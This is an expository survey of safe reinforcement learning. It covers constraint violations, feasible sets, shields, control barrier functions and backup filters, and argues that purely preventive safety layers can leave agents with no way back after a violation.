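# Recovery after a safety violation: why preventive methods can leave learning agents stuck, and what has been tried

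## Safe learning, constraint violations and the meanings of recovery

Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error and must respect stated limits both during and after learning. Most of its methods are preventive and try to keep the agent out of forbidden states. Recovery concerns what happens when something has gone wrong or is about to, but researchers use the word for several different things.

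In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps. At each step it observes a *state* (for a car, its position and speed), takes an *action* such as braking, receives a number called the *reward*, and ends up in a new state. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it so that the agent collects more reward. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end point. Training usually aims to maximize the expected value of the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

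That sum does not rule out any particular state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a drone that achieves high throughput by flying too close to obstacles and a robot that learns quickly because it keeps crashing. Designers therefore add *constraints*. Many papers attach a cost to bad events and require the expected total cost to stay below a limit. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that this averages the danger over a whole trip, whereas a car has to keep its distance at every moment. They put the constraint on each state instead. Here g(s) denotes a number that is zero or less when state s satisfies the constraint and positive when it does not. A *violation* is a state with g(s) > 0 or, more broadly, any state or outcome that a stated constraint forbids.

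### Safe now, but not for long

The *safe set* contains all states that satisfy the constraint now. The *feasible set* is smaller and contains only the states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint from now on.

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between the safe set and the feasible set with a car that is heading for a wall and can brake at no more than 10 m/s². A car at speed v needs v²/20 metres to stop, so a state is feasible only if the wall is at least that far away. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs 20 metres. If it is only 15 metres from the wall, it is in the safe set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the feasible set. Even with full braking, it satisfies the constraint for one more second and then hits the wall at 10 m/s.

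How far ahead a controller plans strongly affects whether it stays safe. Yang and colleagues ran a controller that planned five steps ahead, each a tenth of a second long. It kept driving while its forecast showed no collision, and by the time it braked as hard as it could, no action could prevent the crash. With a ten-step forecast, the controller stayed safe from nearly all the states where safety was possible.

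Feasibility also depends on the policy. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy never violates the constraint. A half-trained driving policy can crash from a state where a better one would have stopped in time. In Yang and colleagues' braking experiments, the feasible set was small after 10 training iterations and close to the best possible after 10,000. We should therefore expect a learning agent to violate constraints that a fully trained one would satisfy.

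All these definitions count the present moment, so a violating state is never feasible, however easily the agent could leave it. This has an odd consequence. Yu and colleagues measure a state by the worst value of g on the path ahead, starting with the current value:

V(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of g(sₜ).

Suppose a car has stopped one metre inside a buffer zone, so that g = 1. The worst value of g on its path is 1 whether it reverses out or stays there forever. For starting states outside the largest feasible set, Yu and colleagues drop the reward and train the policy only to minimise V, which is this worst value, so the agent has no reason to leave. Yang and colleagues instead minimise a feasibility function at the *next* state. If that function is the same worst-case measure, the agent does have a reason to leave, because reversing one step lowers the worst value still to come.

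### Staying correct and becoming correct again

Computer scientists met this gap half a century ago in networks of machines. *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1974) describes the standard way of keeping processes in step. Before a process makes any move that could take the system out of a "legitimate" state, a test decides whether it may proceed or has to wait. A *safety filter* does much the same job for a learning agent by checking its proposed actions and replacing unsafe ones. Shields and control barrier functions are two kinds of safety filter. Dijkstra observed that in all the distributed designs he knew, a system that entered an illegitimate state could remain there forever, and usually did.

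He called a system *self-stabilizing* if it reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves, whatever state it starts in and whatever order the machines move in. In his first solution, the machines form a ring, and each holds a whole number and can read its left neighbour's number. The bottom machine may move when its number equals its neighbour's. It then adds 1 to its number, going back to 0 after the largest allowed value. Every other machine may move when its number differs from its neighbour's, and it then copies its neighbour's number. The ring is in a legitimate state when exactly one machine may move.

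Suppose an error leaves a ring of three machines, each holding a number from 0 to 2, at 0, 1, 2, with the bottom machine listed first. The state is illegitimate because two machines, the middle and the last, may now move. If the middle machine moves, the numbers become 0, 0, 2. If the last one moves, they become 0, 1, 1. Either move restores order, since only one machine may move next. No machine has to detect the error, because the ring's normal rules also repair it.

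Arora and Gouda (1993), in *Closure and convergence*, turned this into a general definition of fault tolerance with two conditions. *Closure* means that faults may push the system out of its legal states, but only into some larger set, which it does not leave. *Convergence* means that once the faults stop, the system returns to a legal state. Control theorists call a set *invariant* if a system that starts in it stays in it. Invariance of the safe set means that a correct system stays correct, while convergence to the safe set means that an incorrect system becomes correct again, and a system can have either property without the other.

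Lundström, Raynal and Schiller (2022), in *Self-stabilizing Total-order Broadcast*, use closure in a narrower sense, to mean that a system stays correct if it starts correct and meets only the failures its designers foresaw. They point out that nobody can guarantee this against unforeseen failures, so they also prove convergence. The argument applies fairly directly to learning agents, because a safety filter's guarantee depends on assumptions about the world that a gust of wind or a faulty sensor can break.

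A convergent system may still be unable to recover from some states. Gärtner's 1999 *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* illustrates this with a small program whose variable x alternates between 1 and 2. A fault can set x to 0, and a repair action then sets it to 1. Gärtner calls 1 and 2 legal, 0 illegal, and 3 untolerated, because no action leads back from 3. Adding a repair action for 3 would make it merely illegal, so the states a program can recover from are partly the designer's choice. A robot's recovery is also limited by physics, since adding code cannot straighten a bent arm.

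Gärtner also distinguished "fail-safe" programs, which stay safe under faults but may stop making progress, from "nonmasking" ones, which may violate safety temporarily but do resume normal operation. Research had long favoured continuous safety, and he called nonmasking tolerance the field's "ugly duckling". He thought it useful where complete protection would take too many resources or is provably impossible. Safety and progress also need different mechanisms. In *Detectors and Correctors*, Arora and Kulkarni (1998) built a theory of fault tolerance from the two kinds of component in the title. According to Gärtner, detection alone can be enough to preserve safety, but resuming progress also requires correction, which depends on detection and is harder to achieve.

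### Violations that end everything and violations that do not

An agent can recover from a violation only if it can still act afterwards. A robot that has driven off a ledge and smashed cannot, so only prevention helps with that kind of violation. A car over the speed limit, or a robot standing too close to a person, still has its full set of actions, some of which lead back to the safe set and some further away from it.

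Whether an agent can recover from a violation depends as much on how the constraint is worded as on the environment. If the rule is "do not hit the wall", a fast car that breaks it is wrecked, but if the rule is "stay two metres from the wall", the same car can break it, notice and move back. Adding a margin therefore means that the agent can commit a violation it survives before it reaches the fatal one, so it makes sense to ask how the agent behaves inside the margin.

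Experimenters can also make a survivable violation final by ending the episode whenever one occurs. This is convenient, but the agent then gets no experience of acting inside the forbidden region, and tests that end this way cannot show whether it would have got out.

### Four things called recovery

*Early recovery* means turning back from a risky state before any violation. *Recovery RL* (2020) is the clearest example. Its task policy pursues only the reward, and a separate recovery policy takes control when a violation is likely. In one test, a physical robot had to avoid obstacles using camera images, so recovery meant steering away before hitting one. The "recovery-based shielding" of *RECREG* (2026) is also a form of early recovery. The task policy acts as long as the state is in a set from which a backup policy is estimated to be safe enough. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

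The adjective "recoverable" is even more misleading than the noun "recovery", because readers may take it to mean "able to come back after a violation". *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses it for states that satisfy every constraint and from which a trusted controller can keep the system safe. Yu and colleagues likewise use "recoverable set" as another name for the feasible set.

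*Re-entry* means returning to the safe set after a violation. A car that passes a 50 km/h sign at 70 km/h is in violation from the sign onwards, and re-enters the safe set when it has slowed to 50. It may have broken no rule before the sign, so an agent can need re-entry even if it has prevented every violation until then. Dijkstra's ring is an example of re-entry in a computer network, because it returns to order after an error. Natural measures of re-entry are whether the agent gets back, how long it takes, and how much worse the violation becomes on the way.

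*Remediation* means repairing the consequences. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, describe a software agent that installs a routine update from a vendor's official server. Attackers have compromised the server, and the update enrols the machine in a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Every step looked safe when the agent took it. The agent could cut the network connection and kill the malicious process, restore a backup, or wipe the disk, reinstall everything and change all the passwords. These options differ in speed, thoroughness and side effects, and Li and colleagues treat the choice among them as a matter of human preference. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes an agent that tidies a directory and silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. That agent can stop overwriting files at once, but stopping doesn't restore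 the lost files, so re-entry and remediation need separate names.

The *return of control* means handing the system back from the safety layer to the main controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) studies it in a wheeled robot that follows a path. The robot uses the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a verified, more cautious one. A decision module switches to the cautious controller when the capable one's action would be unsafe, and switches back once the system has recovered. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and stable before switching back. A robot can fail to return control without violating any constraint, in which case it stays under the cautious controller and performs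 poorly.

"Recovery" can also refer to training rather than the agent's path through the world. *CSPO* (2026) uses "safety recovery" to mean that a policy whose expected cost has risen above its limit gets back below it as training continues, and measures how quickly this happens with a metric called Time-To-Safety. A policy can recover in this sense by visiting forbidden states less often, without getting any better at leaving them.

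Results for one kind of recovery do not carry over to another. *Recovery RL* reports trading off violations against task successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than earlier methods in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently in physical experiments. This is good evidence that its agents violate constraints less often for the same number of task successes, but it doesn't show what they do after a violation. *RECREG* proves that its agent satisfies the constraint, assuming that every starting state already meets the safety requirement under the backup policy, so the theorem does not cover an agent that starts in a state that fails the requirement. Conversely, a method that reliably recovers from bad software updates may not make them any less likely.

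### Two small examples

Two toy systems are simple enough to follow every step of these distinctions.

The first is a robot on a line. Its position is x, and at each moment it chooses a velocity u between −1 and 1. The constraint is x ≥ 0. Unlike the car, this robot has no momentum and can stop at once by choosing u = 0, so the safe set and the feasible set are the same. Negative positions do not damage the robot. From x = −2, it can return to the safe set in two units of time at full speed, but if it chooses u = 0, it stays at −2.

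The second is a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. In each step the agent moves left or right or stays, and moving into an end wall leaves it in place. The rule forbids cell 0, but entering it does not end the episode. Again every safe cell is feasible, since the agent can always stay. The agent can enter cell 0 only by moving left from cell 1, and can leave it only by moving right.

The corridor shows that a policy can have either invariance or convergence without the other. A policy that always stays has only invariance, because an agent that starts in cells 1 to 4 remains safe, but one that starts in cell 0 never leaves it. A policy that moves right in cell 0 and left everywhere else has only convergence, because it brings the agent out of cell 0 but then sends it back, so the agent alternates between cells 0 and 1 forever. A policy that moves right in cell 0 and stays everywhere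 else has both properties.

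## The case for prevention: how shields and barrier functions keep an agent safe

The argument for prevention is a proof by induction. By definition, every feasible state has at least one action that leads to another feasible state. An agent that starts in the feasible set and takes only such actions therefore remains in the set at every step. Since every feasible state satisfies the constraint, the agent never violates it and never needs to recover.

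Prevention matters most when the damage is permanent. An agent can stay within an expected-cost budget and still fail catastrophically on a rare run, so for such cases *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero.

The hard part is looking far enough ahead to avoid states like the car's, 15 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. A safety filter therefore has to compute or estimate where the feasible set ends, and the main kinds of filter differ mostly in how they do this.

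### Shields

A shield starts from a model of the environment, which lists the states, the actions available in each, and the states each action may lead to. The designer marks some states as unsafe. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains the strictest kind of shield as a game in which the agent picks an action and the environment then picks the worst outcome the model allows.

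The algorithm begins with the set of all states not marked unsafe. It deletes every state in which no action is guaranteed to keep the agent inside the set. Each deletion may leave a neighbouring state without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats the check until it finds nothing to delete. The remaining states form the feasible set, or "winning region". The shield permits only actions that are guaranteed to keep the agent in this region.

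In the five-cell corridor, the set starts as cells 1 to 4. The agent can safely stay in each of them, so the algorithm deletes nothing, and the shield blocks only one action, moving left in cell 1. If cell 1 is icy, and the agent may slide into cell 0 whatever it does there, the algorithm deletes cell 1. It then rechecks cell 2 and keeps it, because the agent can still safely stay there. The winning region is now cells 2 to 4, and the shield blocks moving left in cell 2.

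The overview article describes a drone flying between buildings in a south-west wind. One cell beside a building is dangerous because the wind can blow the drone into the building whether it flies north or east. Working backwards, the algorithm also deletes cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps. Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model, which can be enormous. Designers shrink the model by leaving out features that do not affect safety, such as temperature, and the best current methods can handle billions of states.

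A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Post-shields are easier to add to an existing learning algorithm, but they can confuse the learner. Suppose an agent in cell 1 proposes "left" and the shield makes it stay. If the training code credits the resulting reward to "left", the agent learns something false about moving left. The article therefore recommends crediting the reward to the action the agent actually carried out.

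Worst-case reasoning can be too strict. If a sensor has any chance of failing, there may be no state from which safety is certain. A *probabilistic* shield permits an action if, after taking it, the agent can keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps at or below a threshold ε. The limit of h steps is needed because even a tiny risk at every step makes a violation almost certain over unlimited time.

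Suppose the agent slides off the ice into cell 0 2% of the time. If it steps from cell 2 to cell 1 and leaves again at once, its risk is 2%. A shield with ε = 0.05 allows this, but one with ε = 0.01 does not. However, the shield checks each step separately and does not count the risks the agent has already taken. An agent that steps onto the ice 50 times has a 64% chance of sliding into cell 0 at least once, even though the shield allows every step.

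The overview article tests such shields on a simulated drone, with a 5% chance of the wind displacing it and a horizon of 20 steps. With ε = 0, the drone learned to fly the long way round a building and earned a lower reward. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, keeping slightly further from them than an unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and earned higher rewards at these two settings than with no shield or with ε = 0, but it committed more violations than with ε = 0.

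Designers can compute a shield this way only if they have a model. *RECREG* instead estimates its safe region during training, and the region grows as the backup policy improves.

### Control barrier functions

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so a designer cannot list all its states. A control barrier function (CBF) reduces safety to a rule about a single number, h, which is non-negative exactly on the safe set. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem Nagumo published in the 1940s. Under the theorem, a set is invariant (a system that starts inside it stays inside) exactly when h is not decreasing at any point on the set's boundary, where h = 0.

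Nagumo's condition places no limit on the robot until it reaches the boundary. Some later methods required h never to decrease anywhere in the safe set, which is too strict because the robot could then never move closer to the boundary. The CBF condition is a compromise:

dh/dt ≥ −a·h, where a is a positive constant.

Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. Closer to the boundary it must fall more slowly, and at the boundary it must not fall at all. Therefore h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−at), so if h starts positive, it stays positive. Ames and colleagues also allow other increasing functions of h in place of a·h, as long as they are zero when h is zero.

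For the robot on a line, h = x and dh/dt is its velocity u. With a = 1, the rule is u ≥ −x. At x = 0.5, the robot may approach the boundary at a speed of no more than 0.5, and at x = 0.1, no more than 0.1. If it starts at 0.5 and always moves left as fast as the rule allows, it is at about 0.18 after one unit of time and 0.07 after two, and it never reaches 0. (If x is negative, the same rule demands a positive velocity, which matters after a violation.)

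The filter then changes the task policy's proposed action as little as possible, by solving

minimise ½‖u − u_task‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −a·h.

This is a *quadratic program*, a standard kind of optimisation problem. For many robots, dh/dt depends linearly on the action, so the problem can be solved quickly enough to run at every control step. If the robot at x = 0.5 proposes a velocity of −0.8, the filter changes it to −0.5, while a proposal of +0.3 passes unchanged.

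Finding a suitable h is often much harder. For the car, h = d − v²/20, the distance that would be left after an emergency stop, is a better choice than d, the distance to the wall. At 15 metres and 20 m/s, d is positive even though no amount of braking can keep it positive, whereas h is −5. This h is non-negative on the feasible set rather than on the whole safe set, and full braking is always enough to stop it falling. Such a formula is easy to find for one car and one wall, but Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) note in *Policy Library CBF* that finding a CBF for a nonlinear system is difficult in general.

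### Predictive and backup filters

A designer who knows one reliable escape manoeuvre can avoid computing the feasible set in advance. The filter simulates each proposed action followed by the manoeuvre, and accepts the action only if the simulated path stays safe and ends in a *terminal safe set*, where the agent can remain safe indefinitely.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 25 metres from the wall, and the filter checks its actions every tenth of a second. The escape manoeuvre is full braking, which takes 20 metres to stop the car, and the terminal safe set is standing still. The task policy proposes keeping the same speed. This would leave the car 23 metres from the wall, so the filter accepts. It accepts again at the next step, which takes the car to 21 metres. Another step at that speed would leave 19 metres, so the filter rejects the proposal, and the car brakes and stops one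 metre short of the wall.

The guarantee again works by induction. The filter accepts an action only after finding an escape from the next state, so if it rejects the next proposal, the agent can carry out that escape. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, describes this method, known as model predictive shielding. A *backup CBF* uses the same kind of simulation but adjusts the proposed action instead of switching to the escape. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares these two designs and a third, gatekeeper, by the set of states in which each leaves the proposed action unchanged.

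A filter can prevent every violation and still keep the agent from finishing its task, because the escape manoeuvre usually takes no account of that task. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' simulations, the goal lay behind two rotating walls with narrow openings. Whenever the agent tried to pass the first opening, the backup policy pushed it out again, and most agents trained this way never got through. The researchers added a planner that looks five steps ahead for the most rewarding route through states where the escape still works. In the version with thicker walls and an agent steered by acceleration, this cut the average number of interventions per episode from 240 to 24 and raised the return from −0.9 to 13.0.

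Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, trained a four-legged robot to navigate with a backup filter in place. Ten times a second, the policy proposes a forward, sideways and turning speed. The filter simulates a stopping manoeuvre over the next four seconds and checks 20 moments along it against each of 120 laser distance readings. It also checks that the robot ends in a terminal safe set.

Cinun and Hu combine the safety checks into one number that is never larger than the smallest safety margin, so the robot passes every check if that number is non-negative. The filter then has only one constraint and can use a formula. This cut the total time to 2.5 milliseconds, from about 31 milliseconds for a quadratic program with a separate constraint for every check.

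They tested the robot on three simulated maps, each less like the training maps than the last, and on two real obstacle courses. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| | Small change | Medium change | Large change | Real course 1 | Real course 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| CBF filter without look-ahead | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Backup filter | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 76.7 |

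Looking ahead clearly helped. A slower filter with the same simulated stop did slightly better on the most changed map, succeeding 67.4% of the time, so the gain probably didn't come mainly from the faster formula. The filter also affected what the policy learned. On the training maps, the policy succeeded 95.1% of the time even with the filter switched off. When Cinun and Hu kept the filter but stopped the training algorithm from accounting for how the filter changes actions, success on the most changed map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%.

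Even with the full method, 38.6% of runs on that map ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. These failures are consistent with the paper's safety theorem, which covers a simplified robot with a continuously running filter. It doesn't account for what happens between updates, obstacles the laser can't detect, or errors in how the legs follow commands. Each failure ended the run, so the tests provide no evidence about re-entry.

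A filter that relies on one escape manoeuvre can fail if that manoeuvre stops working. Kim and colleagues therefore simulate a library of manoeuvres in parallel, such as braking, swerving left and swerving right. Their filter discards any that break a constraint or leave no permitted action. From the rest, it selects the one that leaves the widest range of permitted actions, then changes the proposed action as little as necessary to bring it within that range. The selected manoeuvre is used only to set the range, so the robot need not carry it out.

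Kim and colleagues tested this in simulations where conditions changed during the run:

- In a hospital corridor, a robot met stretchers that filled the corridor and moved faster than it could, so it had to duck into a side room. It succeeded in 86 of 100 cases, while six alternative filters managed at most 14. One of those alternatives used the same library but picked whichever manoeuvre required the smallest immediate change, and it succeeded only once.
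- On a road with a patch of black ice, the library filter had no failures in 100 trials at 10 m/s. Filters with a single manoeuvre failed in 14% to 82% of trials. Another filter with several manoeuvres also had no failures but took about 83 times as long to compute each step.
- In a warehouse with 45 moving obstacles, a drone failed in 8 of 100 trials when its library had four flight directions and in none when it had 64. The alternatives failed in 68 to 85.

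The advantage was smaller in another drone test, where the library succeeded in all 100 trials and a filter with a single manoeuvre succeeded in 99. A library manoeuvre that passes the check is guaranteed to be safe only for the next few seconds, because it need not end in a terminal safe set. If no manoeuvre passes, the filter uses the one with the best safety margin, without any guarantee.

### Whether prevention costs performance

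A common objection to safety filters is that an agent which may not explore freely will end up with a worse policy. Oh and colleagues prove that this need not happen. Their theorem concerns a *perfect* filter, which replaces an action if and only if it could take the agent out of the largest feasible set. With such a filter:

- the agent stays in the feasible set throughout training, whatever learning algorithm it uses;
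- any algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place;
- a policy that is close to optimal with the filter is, when run through the same filter, equally close to the best policy that never violates the constraint.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The filter leaves safe actions alone, so the agent can still carry out every safe policy, including the best one. It replaces every unsafe action, so the agent cannot gain anything by proposing one. In the corridor, proposing "left" in cell 1 becomes another way of staying there. An agent may well learn to propose it, which is harmless as long as nobody removes the filter.

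The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in the feasible set, that the environment and rewards do not change over time, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists. It concerns the eventual result of training and does not guarantee fast learning. A filter that is stricter than necessary can still reduce the reward the agent collects. For instance, if the filter also barred cell 1 in the ice-free corridor, the agent could never collect a reward placed there.

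Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark suite. In *Goal*, the car drives to a target while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In *Circle*, it follows a circle as fast as possible without crossing a wall. They tested two filters. One simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. The other used a neural network's estimate of whether the action was safe.

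In five training runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The neural network filter allowed some, but fewer than either of two standard learning methods without a filter. Final rewards with both filters were at least as high as with those methods, and on *Circle* the simulating filter did considerably better. This is good evidence that prevention can coexist with high performance, although in both tasks the car can easily escape danger by stopping.

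For more complex robots, researchers often have to learn the filter, so proofs about a perfect filter no longer apply directly. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for the closest action that is safe according to a learned estimate, and uses a learned fallback policy if it finds none. *FAITH* (2026) also learns its filter, and states that its lemma about the ideal filter is not a guarantee for the deployed controller.

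### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees differ in detail, but they all depend on some version of the following assumptions.

- *A safe start.* The induction needs a first feasible state. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, even build this into their definition of safety, under which a system is safe if it never enters the unsafe set from a permitted starting state. Someone may switch a robot on while a person is already standing too close to it.
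- *A correct model.* If the model wrongly labels a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. The car's formula assumes braking at 10 m/s². On ice that allows only 2.5 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 80 metres to stop instead of 20.
- *Bounded disturbance.* If wind pushes the robot on the line to the left at a speed of 0.2, then u = 0 satisfies the rule at the boundary but the robot still drifts across it. Changing the rule to u ≥ −x + 0.2 solves this, but only for winds up to that strength.
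- *Accurate sensing.* A filter can only keep the robot away from obstacles that its sensors detect in the right place. Cinun and Hu's theorem, for example, does not cover hidden obstacles or arbitrary errors in the laser readings.
- *Unchanged constraints.* Kim and colleagues point out that a newly detected obstacle can make a region unsafe that the robot had previously treated as safe. A lower speed limit has the same effect, as it did for the car passing the 50 km/h sign.

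## The objection: why a purely preventive layer may offer no way back

A safety filter's guarantee holds only if the assumptions just listed are true. The objection concerns what happens when one of them is false, and it has three premises:

1. The assumptions behind a preventive layer sometimes fail.
2. When they fail, the agent can end up in a state that the guarantee does not cover.
3. The designers built the layer to keep the agent inside the feasible set, not to choose well outside it.

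The safety proof therefore gives no reason to expect the layer to bring the agent back. This doesn't mean the agent will get stuck, since the layer's actions outside the set may happen to be good ones.

*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) illustrates the first two premises with an example. A robot has to travel from an assembly area to a loading area without ever sharing a region with an obstacle. The user states that the obstacle does not move, and an algorithm computes a strategy that sends the robot through an aisle. The obstacle then moves into the aisle. The strategy has to keep the robot safe only if the obstacle stays still, so the robot may now drive into the obstacle's region even though the algorithm made no mistake.

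The third premise follows from how researchers define a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) defines it by a condition that applies only while the agent is in the winning region. Outside that region, a shield can permit every action or none and still meet the definition.

In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) also criticize most existing shields for leaving the agent without guidance in states where no action meets all the safety requirements at once. They therefore check before deployment that their shield will always find a safe action. However, the shield's memory can represent only histories without a violation, so the check does not cover an agent that has already committed one.

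The wording of the rule, the filter's set of permitted actions, and the agent's training can each leave the agent with no way back to safety.

### Rules that one violation breaks for good

Computer scientists often write a safety rule about a whole run rather than a single state. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning α such that

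αβ ∉ P for every infinite continuation β.

In the five-cell corridor, an agent that visits cells 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and then stays in cell 2 forever, has broken the rule "never enter cell 0", just as an agent that stays in cell 0 has. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) calls such a violation irremediable because nothing the agent does later can correct it.

Violations are also permanent in monitors, programs that read a run as it unfolds and report whether it has broken a rule. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) represents a safety property as a simple machine that changes state as it reads the run. When the bad thing happens, the machine has no move defined, so it rejects the run whatever comes next. According to *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the monitor for any safety property that a run can break has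 a state that signals a violation. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023) proves that, for its own monitors, no further behaviour cancels the verdict.

This permanence is useful to an accident investigator, who needs to know whether a car ran a red light at any point. But after a violation, a filter can't use the verdict to choose between actions, because the verdict is the same for all of them. *RECREG* combines the agent's state with the state of such a monitor, and trains its backup policy on a cost that is equal for all violating runs. This is a sensible way to minimize the probability of a first violation, but afterwards every continuation has the same cost, so in cell 0 moving right scores no better than staying.

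The rule "whenever the agent is in cell 0, it later leaves" avoids this. It is what Alpern and Schneider call a *liveness* property, which a run can still satisfy after any finite beginning. But the rule is weak because it sets no deadline and allows the agent to alternate between cells 0 and 1 forever. Adding a deadline, such as "leave within three steps", turns it back into a safety property, which the agent permanently violates by staying too long. A filter that checks only the agent's current position avoids a permanent verdict, but it can still run out of permitted actions.

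### No admissible action

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, compute shields for rules that limit speed and acceleration as well as position. Such a shield depends on the agent's last few positions. For each sequence of positions long enough to test the rules, the algorithm permits an action only if every position that could follow satisfies the rules. If no action qualifies, the algorithm puts the sequence into a "conflict set" and works backwards to keep the agent from reaching it. This is right for prevention, but if the agent reaches such a sequence anyway, the shield permits no action.

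Suppose a car is moving at 3 cells per step when the speed limit drops to 1, and the car may change its speed by at most 1 at each step. The speed rule requires its next speed to be 1 or less, while the acceleration rule requires it to be 2 or more. No action satisfies both rules, so the list of allowed actions is empty. Yet the car could get back within the limit in two steps by slowing to 2 and then to 1.

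A control barrier function can have the same problem. For the robot on a line at x = −2, the rule u ≥ −x requires a velocity of at least 2, but the robot's top speed is 1, so the quadratic program has no solution, even though the robot could drive back at full speed.

### The corridor at cell 0

Suppose a gust of wind pushes the agent into cell 0 of the ice-free corridor. The winning region is cells 1 to 4, and one move to the right would bring the agent back. Whether the shield selects that move depends on the shield's implementation.

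One programmer stores the shield as a table of the permitted actions for each feasible cell. The table has entries for cells 1 to 4 and none for cell 0, so the shield returns nothing when the agent is in cell 0.

Another programmer uses the rule in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). This shield accepts a proposed action if it leads to a state in the winning region, and otherwise substitutes one that does. In cell 0, "left" and "stay" would both keep the agent there, so the shield replaces either one with "right". The two shields permit the same actions in cells 1 to 4 and offer the same guarantee there. The other agent is stuck because of its table, since the corridor allows a way out of cell 0.

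The substitution rule also fails if the shield's state includes a monitor's permanent verdict, as in *RECREG*, because no next state is then in the winning region. It fails, too, when the agent is more than one step from that region. Suppose the constraint forbids both cell 0 and cell 1. Moving right from cell 0 now leads to another forbidden cell, so the rule finds no action, although two moves would be enough. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a shield blocks every action that ends outside the winning region because no strategy can ensure the specification from there. For an agent already two steps outside, this reasoning also rules out the first step back. A designer could solve this by storing each cell's distance from the winning region and having the shield choose an action that reduces it.

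### No experience of what comes after

A learned policy could provide a way back, but it gets no practice in forbidden states if every episode ends at the first violation. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) notes that an unsafe state is often an end state, in which the agent can take no further actions. *Recovery RL* also assumes that an episode ends at a violation, so the example data it learns from show ways of violating the constraint but no way out afterwards.

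Ending an episode also changes what the agent learns from the steps before the violation. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on learning to drive without constant resets, sets out the effect for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value Q of each action in each state. The training target for an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′ is

y = r + γ(1 − c) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and c is 1 if the action causes a collision and 0 otherwise. At a collision the second term vanishes. The estimate therefore takes no account of whether the car could have reversed out afterwards or was wrecked.

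Continuing the simulation after a violation is not enough if the training signal still treats all violating states alike. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) distinguish resetting the environment from cutting off the agent's future rewards. They argue that if any violation cuts off all future reward, the agent "does not learn anything" once it is in the forbidden region. They instead reduce future rewards by a fraction δ that grows with the size of the violation. Suppose δ is 0.5 in cell 0. An agent that leaves after one step keeps half of its later reward, while one that leaves after three steps keeps an eighth, so leaving quickly earns more reward.

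Chane-Sane and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms. Cutting off all reward at any violation gave an average total reward of 0. With the graded version, the average was 682.9 and the robot broke a limit on joint torque 0.5% of the time, compared with 593.2 and 8% for a different constrained-learning method. The zero is probably an extreme case, because an untrained robot with so many constraints is likely to break at least one almost immediately. The results show how much time the robot spent in violation but don't show how quickly it got out.

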